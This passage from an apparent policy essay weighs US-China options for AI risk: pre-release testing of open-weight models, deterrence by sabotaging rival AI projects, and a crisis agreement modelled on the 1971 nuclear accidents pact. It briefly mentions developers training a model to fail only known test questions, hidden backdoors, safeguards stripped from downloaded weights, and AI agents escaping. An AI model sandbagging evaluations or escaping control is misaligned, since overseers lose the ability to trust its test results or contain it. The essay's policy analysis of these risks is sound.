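The two governments would also have to agree on how many attempts a test should include. A model that builds a working attack 1% of the time has a 90% chance of passing a test of ten independent attempts, but less than a 2% chance of passing a test of 410, the number Anthropic used with GLM-5.3. A government that wanted to protect its own developers could ask for a test with few attempts.

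The two governments would also have to decide how much of the test to keep secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail only those questions. If the testers hid the questions, the other government couldn't be sure the test was fair. As a partial solution, each side could write half the questions and reveal them after the test.

Such tests can miss backdoors and abilities that a model gains later from retraining or better tools. A pass would therefore mean only that the testers hadn't found the ability.

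Timing is a more serious problem, because by the time a rival can download a model, so can everyone else. An agreement would need a waiting period for outsiders to test the model before its developer published the weights. Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 shows this can work, since British and American testers published their assessment before the deadline for releasing the weights. China's draft export controls wouldn't be enough, because only Beijing would get advance notice of a release.

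The rule would also restrict China more than the United States, because Chinese companies publish many of their strongest models, while the best American ones are closed. Beijing would want something in return. Gilad Abiri, who wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, suggests in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements could also cover closed models, which would be fairer but harder to check. Chinese testers would have to either use a closed American model through its public service, with the filters on, or trust an American auditor.

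Neither kind of test would cover a model on a military network. A government could obey the rule for every published model and still give one without safeguards to its own forces or to a militia. Strict rules on publication might make secret models more attractive, because a company could avoid the test by not publishing its model.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a way to restrain rivals who don't trust each other enough for a treaty. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each state knows this, so none would make the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compares it to the Cold War's nuclear standoff, in which each side could destroy the other.

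A state would first spy on its rival's project, then quietly sabotage it, for example by corrupting a training run. If that failed, the state could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally the building itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states can already do much of this, so they see their account as partly a description of the present. To keep the situation stable, they recommend that governments make clear how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to know that nobody is making a bid for dominance.

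The idea is attractive because it reduces what a state can gain by racing alone. A country that expects to lose its project just before it succeeds has much less reason to skip precautions. No court or inspector has to enforce anything, and a government that breaks off talks still faces the threat of losing its project.

A threat to attack a rival's AI projects works only if each side can tell when the other has gone too far. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a training run for a dangerous model may look much like one for an ordinary product. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. If AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, governments might have only weeks to notice and respond.

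Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined state. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on to install more. An AI developer can keep copies of its weights in several places and resume from the last undamaged copy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that missiles might be the only threat left. Their worry is serious because it is hard to believe that a nuclear power would bomb another's data centres over a danger it couldn't prove. But perhaps a small chance of such an attack would be enough to deter.

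A constant threat of sabotage would also undermine the incident channel. If both countries were known to corrupt each other's training runs, a government that called to say its AI agents had escaped by accident would struggle to convince anyone.

Deterrence by sabotage does little about weakly guarded tools, because it applies to projects that a state is still building in a known place. Once a company publishes a model's weights, there is nothing left to sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat terrorists as a separate problem, and propose that states address it by tracking advanced chips and guarding weights. That requires the rules and cooperation that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary.

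### The 1971 accidents agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on safety measures during a much more dangerous race, the nuclear arms race. On 30 September 1971 they signed the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, which did not limit how many weapons either side could build.

Each side promised to maintain and improve its own precautions against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, "as it deems necessary". If an unexplained incident might lead to a nuclear explosion and could create a risk of war, each would notify the other at once and try to make the weapon harmless. They would also warn each other if their early-warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, where this could create such a risk. Each would announce planned missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's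 direction. For urgent messages, they would use the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which they had set up in 1963 and agreed to improve on the same day as this agreement.

The arms race continued. The Soviet stockpile of nuclear warheads roughly tripled over the next fifteen years, and both countries deployed missiles that could each hit several targets. The two governments were no less hostile and were still trying to get ahead, but they had found a few precautions that helped both of them without helping either one win.

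Similarly, the US and Chinese armed forces have rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea, and met in Shanghai to review them in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The two sides remain rivals, but both want to avoid accidental collisions.

An AI version of the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents would be easiest to write for accidents like the one at Hugging Face. Each country could promise to maintain its own precautions against AI agents breaking into the other's systems, and to warn the other when those precautions fail. Neither would lose much by keeping the promise, so it could last with weak checks and hardly any penalty for breaking it, as the 1971 agreement did.

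But AI differs from nuclear weapons in who controls it. In 1971 two governments controlled every warhead the agreement covered, and each could order its own officers to report an accident. Private companies build most AI tools, and a government may learn of an accident from the newspapers. AI models can also be copied, unlike warheads. A lock on an American warhead protected the Soviet Union for as long as the lock worked, but once someone downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards, those safeguards no longer protect anyone from that person.

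The two governments in 1971 also shared an interest in the precautions they chose. An accidental explosion could have started a war that destroyed both, and a lock that prevented accidents didn't make the weapon less useful in a deliberate war. Some AI safeguards, such as protection against agent hijacking, are similar, but others interfere with things a government wants to do. A model that refuses to help criminals plan a cyberattack also refuses its own country's spies, unless the developer makes an exception for the spies. A government may therefore want a version without this safeguard for itself, even if it keeps the safeguard on the models it publishes. The 1971 agreement offers no example of rivals giving up such a capability.
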